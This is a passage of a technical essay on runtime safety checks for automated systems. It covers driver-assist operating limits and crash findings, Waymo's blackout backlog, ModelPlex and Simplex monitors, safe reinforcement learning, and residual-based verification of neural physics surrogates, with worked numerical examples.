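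NHTSA declined to develop the verification method and said that it would act if it found a safety defect. The board found that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to check for such limits both contributed to the Delray Beach crash. It has no regulatory power, so it couldn't compel either to change. Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reported that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk in October 2021 that Tesla still hadn't responded after four years.

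Under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla eventually recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver. The update did not confine automatic steering to limited-access roads, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was sufficient. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 death in Key Largo, Florida, where a car on Autopilot had driven through a T-junction. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, and Tesla said it would appeal.

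The two lorry crashes are good evidence that a limit in a manual gives little protection. The car drivers ignored the limit or didn't know about it, although the cars had the information to enforce it. The crashes don't show how many deaths enforcement would have prevented, because both lorry drivers failed to give way and a person driving without Autopilot might have hit the trailer too. Nobody could calculate crash rates inside and outside the domain, because manufacturers didn't have to report how many miles people drove with these systems switched on. The NTSB asked for such figures in 2017.

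### A limit on roads that left the driver unchecked

Ford's BlueCruise comes closer to what the board had asked for. It allows hands-free driving only on approved stretches of highway, which Ford calls Blue Zones, and a camera tracks the driver's eyes. Two cars equipped with BlueCruise nevertheless drove into stationary vehicles on interstate highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and the NTSB published its findings on both crashes in 2026.

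In San Antonio, the driver looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds and received two alerts. In the final five seconds he glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. These glances were too short for him to recognise a stopped car, but each one reset the timer for the next alert. The rule timed each look away separately, so it did not account for the danger of many looks in a row. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, tests for repeated glances as well.

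In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds. She was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators sat a volunteer in a similar car with a phone in that position, and the software consistently classed him as looking at the windscreen. The driver had also been drinking, and she was travelling at 71 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. At 45 mph she would have had a clear view of the stopped car for up to 7.9 seconds, rather than about 5.

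Both cars were on the kind of road BlueCruise was built for, so checking the road could not have helped. A Level 2 system also requires an attentive driver. Ford's software enforced this condition, but it judged attention by where the driver's eyes were pointing, and a distracted driver could pass that check. Enforcing a condition is therefore only as useful as the signal used to check it. A map can usually establish the class of a road, but a camera cannot directly establish whether a driver is paying attention.

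### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so they need another fallback. Waymo programs its cars to treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car may also request confirmation before it proceeds. It can recognise an unusual situation and request help, as a system near the limit of its competence should.

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). At one point the outage affected 130,000 customers. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

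Waymo published its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the outage caused a sudden spike in their requests for confirmation. The resulting backlog delayed some responses, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. As the blackout continued, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

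The figure of 7,000 is hard to interpret because Waymo didn't publish the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that got stuck. It is still clear enough how the delays arose. Operators usually plan a fallback as if requests came independently, one car at a time, so that busy and quiet moments average out. A power cut breaks that assumption because it gives every car in the area the same reason to send a request at the same time.

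Suppose a company runs 800 cars, each car requests help once every ten hours on average, and a remote worker takes half a minute to answer. The fleet makes about 80 requests an hour, and random variation would almost never push that above 110. Ten workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so the company seems to have fifteen times the capacity it needs.

Then the traffic lights go out across the whole service area. Each moving car now reaches 20 dark junctions an hour and requests help at one in five, or four times an hour. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would make 3,200 requests an hour. But cars stop while they wait for an answer, and stopped cars make no new requests. The queue stops growing when 300 cars are moving, because they make 1,200 requests an hour, the most that the ten workers can handle. The other 500 cars are waiting, for an average of 25 minutes each.

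In this example, the fleet fails even though every check works as intended. The calculation also leaves out how stationary cars obstruct one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car separately.

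A sharp rise in alarms is itself useful evidence. Fifty reports of dark signals from neighbouring streets within a minute point to a power cut, whereas a single report may only mean a broken lamp. A fleet-wide monitor could identify the power cut from these reports and send one answer to all the cars. Waymo's remedy is similar in that it gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests.

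Each request this remedy removes was also a chance for a person to catch a mistake. Waymo mentions that police officers had to direct traffic at some junctions during the blackout. A car shouldn't treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but it can't determine whether an officer is there just from knowing that the district has no power. The safest requests to drop are those that nearly always get the same answer. For the rest, a company needs either a fallback that doesn't depend on a quick reply, such as pulling over before the junction, or a fleet small enough for its staff to handle when every car requests help at once.

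### What regulators required in 2026

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system and make a documented safety case for their vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a draft of the parallel technical regulation, adds that manufacturers must describe the domain by geographic limits, road types, weather, light and surrounding traffic. They must also monitor their vehicles in service, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what they learn to update their list of hazards. This last duty would suit hazards like the San Francisco backlog, which appeared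 only at a scale that earlier outages hadn't reached.

The new UN regulation covers systems that perform the whole task of driving, which excludes supervised Level 2 systems such as Autopilot. An earlier UN regulation addressed inattention in lane-keeping systems by requiring the system to warn the driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to switch itself off in a controlled way after a minute. The NTSB contrasted these limits with Autopilot, which allowed drivers to keep their hands off the wheel for minutes.

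The European Union's 2022 type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles require the system to detect when a condition under which it may drive no longer holds, and to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. For cars with a driver, the EU has required new models since 2024, and all new vehicles since July 2026, to have a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction. This system must work whether or not the car is steering itself.

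Federal rules in the United States are much looser for Level 2. Carmakers have to report crashes that involve these systems, but the NTSB found in 2026 that NHTSA had still set no performance standard for monitoring drivers. In 2025 NHTSA also dropped a plan to consider requiring cars to record more data about partial automation. The US has endorsed the UN regulation on driverless systems, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, but that doesn't close the gap the Florida crashes exposed. NHTSA can still act once it finds a defect, as it did with the 2023 recall.

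## A learned controller checked against a proved model of motion

A car on an approved road in good weather can still get too close to an obstacle to stop in time. Whether it can stop depends on its speed, its distance from the obstacle and the strength of its brakes, which the equations of motion relate exactly. Engineers can use these equations to prove that a control rule prevents collisions, then check on the road that the car moves as predicted. The maze robot's designers listed their assumptions but had no proof of what would follow if those assumptions held.

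Suppose a car is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle, and every *T* seconds its software chooses between accelerating at *A* and braking at *b*. If it accelerates from speed *v*, it covers *Tv* + *AT*²/2 metres before the next decision and reaches a speed of *v* + *AT*. It then needs (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*) metres to stop. The sum of the two distances is the smallest gap at which the software may accelerate:

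gap ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*AT*²/2 + *Tv*)

The first term is the stopping distance from the present speed, and the second is the extra distance needed if the car accelerates for one interval before braking. For *v* = 20 m/s (72 km/h), *A* = 2 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *T* = 0.5 s, the terms are 40 m and 14.35 m, so the car needs 54.35 m. If it starts with exactly that much room and accelerates for one interval, it covers 10.25 m and has 44.1 m left. Its speed is then 21 m/s, so it needs 21²/10 = 44.1 m to stop, which is exactly the distance left.

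When the gap is larger than the minimum, the car may accelerate or brake, and a learned controller can pick whichever is better for comfort, fuel or journey time. The proof covers every choice the rule permits, so the engineers don't have to prove anything about the learned controller.

### Deriving the check from the proof

The proof is about equations, and a real car may not move as they predict. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that a safety proof applies to a physical system only to the extent that the model describes it adequately. The same limit affects proposals to check advanced AI against a formal model of the world. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a method that tests the adequacy of a system's model at each step while the system runs.

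Engineers first write the model as a short program that combines control decisions with differential equations. A theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, confirms that every run of the model that starts in a safe state stays safe. The run-time check then tests whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the present one. Searching the possible runs would take too long on the road, so the prover does the difficult algebra in advance and produces a formula that can be evaluated by arithmetic on the measured values. If the formula is true, the step is consistent with the model, and the new state "inherits the safety proof", in the words of *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a safety model for self-driving cars.

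Mitsch and Platzer's main example is a water tank whose level must stay between zero and a maximum *m*. A controller sets the flow at least once every ε seconds, and the tank can drain at no more than one litre per second. The derived formula requires that:

- the chosen flow is between −1 and (*m* − *x*)/ε, where *x* is the previous level
- the new level equals the previous level plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time
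- no more than ε seconds have passed, and neither level is negative

Suppose the maximum is 1, the level is 0.6 and ε is 2 seconds. The controller may then choose a flow of up to 0.2. If it chooses 0.1 and the sensor reads 0.9 two seconds later, the check fails, because the level should be 0.8. The tank isn't full yet, so there is still time to act. A simpler check that compared the level with the maximum would fail only once the tank had overflowed.

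With real sensors, a check that requires exact equality would fail almost constantly. Engineers therefore extend the model with bounds on sensor error, clock drift and disturbances, and prove the extended model safe. The check then tolerates ordinary noise, but the controller has to keep a larger safety margin. In the example, the highest permitted flow falls from 0.2 to about 0.16 if the sensor can be wrong by 0.05, the real flow can exceed the commanded flow by 10% and the clock can run 2% slow.

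Passing this check is stronger evidence than a correct reading from the circuit with two faulty multipliers, because this check concerns only whether the state is safe, and the proof covers every state the model allows, regardless of what produced it. The evidence depends on the sensors being accurate to within the stated error. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

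ModelPlex can produce separate checks for the controller and for the whole model. The controller check tests each command before it takes effect, while the model check compares the measured result with the equations. In a simulation of the tank, the controller commanded too much inflow after 4 seconds. The controller check rejected the command, and a safe default action drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, a disturbance raised the water slightly faster than the commanded flow should have. The controller check couldn't detect the disturbance because the command was acceptable, but the model check detected it at 14 seconds. The disturbance was small enough for the default action to keep the tank safe.

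For models of cruise control, speed-limit control and a ground robot, the software automatically generated controller checks with 78 to 163 arithmetic and logical operations. Whole-model checks were much harder to produce. The newest version of the software generated one only for the water tank. An older version, which needed manual work, produced a formula with 19,850 operations for speed-limit control.

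### Switching to a trusted controller

The safe default action in the tank is an example of the Simplex architecture, an older design that pairs an experimental controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. The experimental controller runs the system as long as it meets its specification and deadlines. Otherwise, a switch gives control to the verified controller. The experimental controller can therefore be a neural network that nobody fully understands, provided the switch always works in time.

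For the car, the trusted controller brakes. The switch is safe only if the car still has room to stop when the brakes take effect. The software checks the gap only every half second, so it must refuse acceleration while there is still room for another half second of driving, which is why the rule includes its second term. The brakes must also be as strong as the proof assumes, and whatever caused the switch must not have disabled them too. Switching controllers also does not help if both rely on the same failed distance sensor.

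Mitsch and Platzer point out that earlier work on Simplex relied on a separate proof that the trusted controller was safe and assumed that the system matched its model. ModelPlex uses the same kind of switch but also checks that assumption.

### An alarm that comes too late

On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 3 m/s². Suppose it is again travelling at 20 m/s, 54.35 m from the obstacle, and the software still uses 5 m/s² and so lets it accelerate. Half a second later the car has 44.1 m left but needs 21²/6 = 73.5 m to stop.

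The model check has found nothing wrong so far, because a wet road gives enough grip to accelerate at 2 m/s². The first evidence of a problem comes after half a second of braking, when the car has slowed by 1.5 m/s instead of 2.5. By then the trusted controller is already braking as hard as the road allows, so the alarm can't help. The car hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h.

The check worked as designed, and the equations were wrong in only one number. Detecting a violation guarantees recovery only if the safety margin covers both what happens before detection and the weaker response available afterwards. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that a deviation may already have made the system unsafe by the time the model check detects it. They add a prediction check, which tests before each command takes effect whether the system would stay safe until the next decision even if the world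 departed from the model by a stated amount. This works only if engineers can put a limit on the departure, because no monitor can guarantee safety when the real system may differ from the model without limit.

For the car, the limit could be a braking strength of at least 3 m/s². The rule then requires 83.75 m before a car travelling at 20 m/s may accelerate, and the wet road no longer violates any assumption. The drawback is that the rule also requires the extra 29 m on every dry road.

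Earlier evidence about the road would allow a smaller gap in dry weather, but the car has only indirect signs of grip until it brakes. To distinguish a road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking from a dry one, the car would have to brake harder than gentle braking at 2 m/s², which both roads allow, even if it tested the brakes while the obstacle was far away. If the obstacle is another moving car, the proof also needs a limit on how hard its driver might brake, which may come from traffic law or from assumptions about reasonable driving.

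### Restricting a learner to proved actions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. This can be dangerous in a real car, because the program may have to crash before it learns to avoid crashing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses ModelPlex checks to restrict the learner. Its method, justified speculative control, tests after every step whether the observed movement fits the model. The learner may choose only actions that the proof covers if the movement fits, and any action if it doesn't.

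The learner gets more freedom after the model makes a false prediction because the model's restrictions may no longer be safe to obey. A forbidden action might even be the one that prevents a crash. But the theorem that guarantees safety applies only while the model is accurate, so the learner has no guarantee from the moment of the violation. The extra freedom doesn't help on the wet road, where no available action would stop the car in time. A single bad sensor reading could also release the learner from a rule that still holds.

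Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another in a straight line and can accelerate, brake or hold its relative speed. They trained one learner with the restriction and one without, then ran each from 12,848 starting positions. In a second experiment, the distance between the cars had a 5% chance of suddenly shrinking by two units, which the model did not allow for. After 100,000 training steps, the results were:

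| Simulated world | Learner | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Restricted | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Unrestricted | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Sudden jumps | Restricted | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Sudden jumps | Unrestricted | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The restriction prevented every crash when the model was accurate, as the theorem guarantees, and almost every crash when the model was slightly wrong. But the restricted car fell too far behind the car in front in 96% of runs. A program that always braked would also avoid crashes, so the absence of crashes doesn't show that the car drove well. The article claims that the restricted learner fell behind less often than the unrestricted one, but its figures show the opposite. The unrestricted learner was also a weak baseline, since it still crashed from 82% of starting positions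 after the longest training.

A variant of the method guides the learner after a violation by rewarding it for returning to conditions that the model describes. At a disturbance rate of 50%, the variant reduced the number of starting positions that led to a crash from 41 to 34. At 5%, the reduction was only from 3 to 2.

### Keeping several models in play

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set of candidate models, each with its own proof. The learner may take only actions that are safe according to every candidate. After each step, the software discards any candidate that contradicts the sensor measurements, so the restrictions loosen as evidence accumulates. Another version of the software favours safe actions whose results will distinguish between the remaining candidates.

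Suppose the car has two candidate models, one with braking at 5 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s². It starts with the stricter rule, so at 20 m/s it accelerates only if the gap is at least 83.75 m. If it then brakes hard and slows at 5 m/s², the software can discard the weaker candidate, and the required gap falls to 54.35 m. If it slows at only 3 m/s², the software discards the stronger candidate. The car was already leaving enough room for weak brakes, so the delay that caused the crash on the wet road no longer matters.

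The researchers proved that the learner stays safe if at least one candidate is accurate throughout. They tested this on simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor, chosen anew for each episode, changed the effect of the car's acceleration commands. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no safety violations, while justified speculative control crashed 204 times. The new method also earned substantially more reward. This test supports the theorem but provides little evidence about what happens when every candidate is wrong, because the designers had included the right kind of error in advance.

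On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 m/s², both candidates in the example would fail. The published program would then permit every action, because no candidate would be left to rule any out. A change in the road surface could cause the same problem. If the car discards the wet-road candidate on a dry stretch and then reaches a wet one, the only accurate model is no longer in the set. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set when the car moves to a new subtask, such as from a junction to a pedestrian crossing, but the road can become slippery during a subtask.

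Adding more candidate models makes it more likely that one is accurate, but leaves fewer actions that all of them permit. The method needs at least one such action in every state. A car surrounded by traffic may have none, because braking is dangerous under one model and continuing is dangerous under another.

### Working out what a neural network has to get right

The car's rule takes the gap to the obstacle as given, but in many vehicles a neural network estimates such quantities from images. Nobody can write equations for how a large network will respond to every possible image. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) leaves the network out of the proof and calculates what conditions the network's outputs must meet for the rest of the system to stay safe.

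The example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A conventional controller uses the two estimates to choose between going straight, turning left and turning right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

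The researchers divided the taxiway into left, centre and right zones and the headings into left, straight and right. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states and transitions. They first confirmed that the system was safe with perfect estimates, then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. Software found the sequences of estimates that could lead to an unsafe state and worked backwards to the point where a different estimate could still have prevented it. Excluding those sequences leaves the weakest assumption, which a network satisfies if and only if it would keep the system safe.

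This assumption can refer to the aircraft's true position, so it is useful for testing networks on labelled images. It is awkward as a monitor because the aircraft doesn't know its true position, which is why it uses the network. The researchers therefore derived a second assumption that refers only to the estimates, and used that as the monitor.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and the network wrongly places it in the left zone. The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft into the right zone, pointing right. Only a left turn is now safe. If the next estimate would cause any other command, the monitor aborts before the controller can act on it. Other errors are harmless. If the network instead reports that the aircraft is in the left zone but pointing back towards the centre, the controller goes straight, as it would have with the correct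 estimate.

The monitor can check the estimates without a second sensor because the starting position and past commands determine where the aircraft should be. The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate model of the aircraft's motion. If a gust of wind pushed the aircraft sideways, the monitor would check the estimates against the wrong position. The model also ends at the abort, so it doesn't show that a moving aircraft can stop before leaving the taxiway.

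Increasing the number of zones from three to 101 grew the description of the controller and aircraft from 99 states to 92,709, but the monitor grew only from 7 states to 301. The software derived the larger monitor in about 82 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues then added the network's error rates, measured on 11,108 images, and used a separate program to confirm that the monitored system never broke either safety rule.

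The monitor would interrupt this network often, so safety in this case comes partly from stopping. In the published model, the network identifies the centre zone correctly 96% of the time but the left zone only 32% of the time. The probability of at least one violation approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though it rises much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The derived assumption still gives developers a better target than general accuracy, because it identifies the errors that endanger the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner was using such conditions to help define requirements for the network.

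### Estimating risk from an uncertain model

A model with fixed transitions suits an aircraft that responds predictably to its controls, but not the vehicles that may cross a runway in front of it. A model of these vehicles has to give the probability of each movement, which engineers rarely know precisely. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn a range for each probability from simulated runs. Their monitor receives only noisy observations, such as the vehicles' apparent positions, and calculates the highest collision risk consistent with those observations and the ranges.

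Suppose, using invented numbers, that vehicles paused at the runway edge 1,000 times in the simulations and drove onto the runway after 20 of those pauses. The learned range for the risk might be 1% to 3%. If a vehicle reversed at the edge only twice and stayed off the runway both times, a simple estimate of the risk is zero, but the range might be 0% to 60%. A monitor that uses the upper end of the range will raise an alarm in the second case because the model has so little data, and it will also raise alarms for known dangers.

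The researchers compared their monitor, which used ranges of probabilities, with an ideal one that knew the true probabilities but received the same noisy observations. In a test with two robots that had to avoid each other, a monitor that learned a single value for each probability underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, while theirs almost never did. Their monitor was also more accurate than two others that learned to predict risk directly from observations, although they note that one of these was designed for systems without random behaviour. To use data efficiently, the learning procedure runs more simulations of the situations where the estimated risk is least certain.

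The caution is guaranteed only if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges, and developers must still supply the list of possible states and movements. When the researchers withheld some relevant variables in a small test based on snakes and ladders, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. Larger models were also a problem. In a landing simulation with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal ones, and a version with 21,520 states did not finish within the 12-hour limit.

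## Neural simulators checked against the equations they imitate

The car on the wet road departed from its model because the model had the wrong braking strength. A neural simulator, by contrast, is a network meant to reproduce what a set of equations predicts. If its output violates those equations, the network is wrong, unless the violation comes from numerical error in the check itself.

The equations are usually partial differential equations, which relate how fast a quantity changes over time to how it varies across space. They describe the motion of air, the spread of heat and the behavior of plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. A conventional solver divides space into a grid and time into short steps, then calculates the values at each step in turn, which can take hours. Engineers therefore train a network, called a neural surrogate, on the solver's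 output until it gives similar answers far faster. Like any learned system, a surrogate also gives answers for conditions that were not in its training data.

Engineers know the equation a neural simulator imitates, so they can put the simulator's prediction into it and measure how much the two sides differ, which is called the residual. They don't need to know the exact solution to do this, because its residual is always zero.

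### Measuring the residual

Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025) based a check on this idea in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*. Their network takes an initial state and predicts the following frames in sequence, each as values on a grid. Their software then estimates rates of change by subtracting neighbouring values, a technique called finite differences.

For example, under the heat equation, each spot on a metal plate warms at a rate of α times the curvature of the temperature around it. On a grid with 1 cm spacing, the curvature is the sum of the four neighbouring temperatures minus four times the temperature in the middle. If the middle is at 20°C and its neighbours are at 22, 21, 21 and 20, the curvature is 84 − 80 = 4. With α = 0.1 cm²/s, the middle should warm by 0.4 degrees per second. If the network's next frame, one second later, has the middle at 20.9°C,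 the residual is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 degrees per second.

The pattern of subtraction is the same for every cell, so the software can run it as a convolution, the operation image networks use to slide a small filter across a picture. Gopakumar and colleagues found that this was about 1,000 times faster than an equivalent calculation with a common numerical library on an ordinary processor. The speed matters because a complex simulation can require billions of these estimates.

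Finite differences are approximate, so even a perfect prediction has some residual on a coarse grid, and a threshold of zero would reject every prediction. The error in the time derivative is especially hard to reduce because training fixes the length of the network's time step, so it can't be shortened just for the check.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past scores into a threshold with a known failure rate. Suppose an engineer has scores from 99 earlier cases and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold. If the next case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of falling at or below the threshold. This holds however good the network is, as long as the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling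 them all together would not change their joint probabilities.

In the usual version, the score is the distance between the prediction and the true answer. The engineer has to run the solver to get the 99 true answers, and then gets an error bar that contains the truth 95% of the time. Gopakumar and colleagues use the size of the residual as the score, so they need only starting conditions and the network's predictions. This gives them a limit that the residual will stay within for 95% of the predictions.

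The researchers can set this limit for each grid cell or for a whole prediction. Limits for each cell show which regions are suspicious, but on a grid of 10,000 cells an average prediction would exceed its limits in about 500. To accept or reject a whole prediction, they divide each residual by its usual spread in that place and take the largest result as the score. This gives much wider limits, which were 50 times as wide as those for single cells in a test on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow.

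The natural fallback is the slow solver, which can recompute any rejected case and supply new training data. Gopakumar and colleagues describe this handover as an option but don't test it. A 95% limit would send about 50 of every 1,000 predictions to the solver even if the network were excellent.

They applied the residual check to two surrogates for tokamaks, ring-shaped fusion devices that hold plasma in magnetic fields. For a model of plasma behavior, the check marked regions where the prediction broke the equations. For a model used in reactor design, it helped identify workable designs and areas that needed more simulations.

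### What the coverage figures measure

The most striking results come from a test on the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. The researchers trained a network on one range of starting conditions and tested it on that range and on a different one, where its error against the solver was about 35 times as large. They compared several ways of setting limits, all with a target of about 95%:

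| Method | What should lie within the limits | Familiar conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | The solver's answer | 91.31% | 30.74% |
| Conformal prediction with new simulations | The solver's answer | 95.56% | 95.54% |
| Conformal prediction with residuals | The prediction's residual | 95.44% | 95.57% |

A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks and uses the spread of their answers as the error bar. Under the shifted conditions, about 69% of the solver's values lay outside this error bar. The method that uses new simulations comes from earlier work by the same group, *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024). The residual method was slightly slower to evaluate, at 34 seconds compared with 26, but it needs no solver runs for calibration.

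The coverage figures can't be compared directly, because the first two methods bound the distance between the prediction and the solver's answer, while the residual method bounds how far the prediction violates the equation. The ensemble failed at bounding the distance to the solver's answer, which the residual method doesn't do at all.

The calibration also differed. Gopakumar and colleagues drew their calibration and test cases from the same range of conditions, so for the shifted test they set the threshold from predictions made under the shifted conditions, while the ensemble's error bars stayed at twice the spread. Once the threshold has been reset, the ranking argument alone gives coverage near 95%, even if the network produces random noise, so coverage hardly changed when the predictions became 35 times worse. A bad model shows up only in the higher threshold needed to let 95% of the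 predictions through.

Suppose the method is used as a monitor, with a threshold of 1 that 5% of predictions exceed under familiar conditions. Conditions then change, and 60% exceed it. An operator who keeps the old threshold sees the alarm rate jump and sends most of the work to the solver. An operator who recalibrates might get a threshold of 8 and an alarm rate of 5% again, though the predictions are no better. Recalibration describes the new residuals correctly but also silences the alarm, so someone has to decide beforehand how large a residual is too large.

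The ensemble can still be useful despite its low coverage. *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* reports that several uncertainty methods fail on inputs even moderately unlike the training data, but that ensembles can still identify the regions with large errors. Even when error bars are much too short everywhere, they can be longest where the errors are largest, which is enough for an engineer who only wants to know where to run the solver first.

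### How a small residual can hide a large error

In the wave equation, another of the test cases, the acceleration at each point is proportional to the wave's curvature there. A field that is zero everywhere at all times has no acceleration or curvature, so its residual is exactly zero. This prediction is still wrong if the simulation should have started with a pulse in the middle. A wave that satisfies the equation but starts in the wrong place is also wrong. The equation has infinitely many solutions, and a residual of zero shows only that the prediction is one of them.

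Including the starting frame in the check would catch a prediction of zero everywhere, because the pulse would have to vanish in a single step. Gopakumar and colleagues leave the initial condition out because the network receives it as an input. In their main experiments, they also leave out the conditions at the edges of the region, though they show that the same method can be applied there.

Small violations can also build up over time. For the equation u′ = u, in which a quantity grows at a rate equal to its size, suppose the prediction has a constant residual of 0.001. The error η then grows according to η′ = η + 0.001. If it starts at zero, it follows

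η(*t*) = 0.001(e^*t* − 1)

which is about 22 at *t* = 10. For u′ = −u, where the quantity shrinks instead, the same residual produces an error that never reaches 0.001.

With the residual fixed at 0.001, whether an error of 22 is serious depends on the starting value. A solution of u′ = u that starts at 1 reaches about 22,026 by *t* = 10, so the prediction is off by 0.1%. A solution that starts at 0.001 reaches about 22, so the prediction is twice the true value.

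The residual check also depends on where the residual is measured. *Astral* (Fanaskov, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that amounts to a stretched string with no load, fixed at both ends. Its shape φ must have no curvature (φ″ = 0), so the right answer is a flat line. A tent shape, with two straight sides meeting at a peak in the middle, also has no curvature except at the peak. Measuring the residual at random points will almost certainly miss the peak, however tall the tent is.

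Finite differences on a regular grid handle this case better, because they compare neighbouring points on both sides of the peak. For a string from −1 to 1 with a peak of height 1, a grid spacing of 0.01 gives a curvature of −200 at the peak. But the same sensitivity can cause false alarms. The ripple 0.001 sin(1000*x*) stays within 0.001 of the flat line, yet its curvature reaches 1,000.

### From a residual to an error bound

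Calculating how large the error can be requires knowing how much the equation amplifies a residual. Most of the work on this concerns physics-informed neural networks, which learn by reducing the equation's residual at chosen points, often without any solver output. A small residual is weaker evidence of accuracy for these networks than for an ordinary surrogate, because they were trained to reduce it.

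Liu, Huang and Protopapas (2023), in *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, start with linear equations in time alone, where the effects of separate disturbances add up. The error then obeys the same kind of equation as the solution, with the residual as its source. Their quick method multiplies the largest residual by a factor that depends on the equation, and it works only if disturbances don't grow exponentially. A slower method, which follows the residual through time, gives tighter bounds and also works for growing solutions. For u′ = u it gives the figure of 22, and no tighter bound is possible because a constant residual of 0.001 produces that error.

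These bounds hold for any network, even an untrained one, as long as it meets the initial conditions exactly. Engineers can guarantee this by multiplying the network's output by 1 − e^(−*t*), which is zero at *t* = 0, and adding the required starting value. Liu and colleagues extend the method to some partial differential equations and to equations with one small nonlinear term. In the nonlinear case, they drop the smallest terms of an infinite series, so the bound holds only if those terms are negligible. *Certified machine learning* (2022) derives guaranteed bounds for linear partial differential equations, again without using the true solution.

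Fanaskov and colleagues use a different kind of bound, an error majorant, which they compute from the prediction and a second function that they are free to choose. For the string, the second function *y* is a separate estimate of the slope. If *s* is the slope of the predicted shape, and ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the integral of a function's square, the error in the slope is at most

(2/π)‖*y*′‖ + ‖*y* − *s*‖

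For the tent of height 1, the slope is 1 on the left and −1 on the right. Choosing *y* = 0 gives a bound of √2 (about 1.41), which equals the true error. The bound therefore detects the tent that random sampling missed. A poor choice of *y* makes the bound larger but never smaller than the true error, so a network can learn *y* alongside the prediction and tighten the bound as it trains.

On average, this method overestimated the error by a factor of 1.5 for a material in which heat, for example, spreads much faster in one direction than in others, and by 1.7 for a substance that spreads while a current carries it along. These are some of the better results. For one version of Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, the average bound was 11 times the average error, and for one diffusion problem it was about 25 times. Someone also has to derive a majorant for each family of equations.

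Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, calculate a limit on the residual over the whole continuous range in which the network will run, including the gaps between measuring points. They tested this on nonlinear equations such as Burgers' equation. Engineers still need another method to work out the error from the residual.

Irregular shapes, such as those of machine parts, cause further difficulty. *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban, 2025) replaces the shape with simpler ones that enclose it or fit inside it. Fast solvers can then use these simpler shapes to calculate upper and lower limits on the error. The method covers steady states, such as the final temperature of a heated part, and changes over time, such as the gradual spread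 of heat. The lower limit would be valuable in a monitor because it can prove that a prediction is wrong by at least a certain amount, which a large residual can't do, as the harmless ripple shows.

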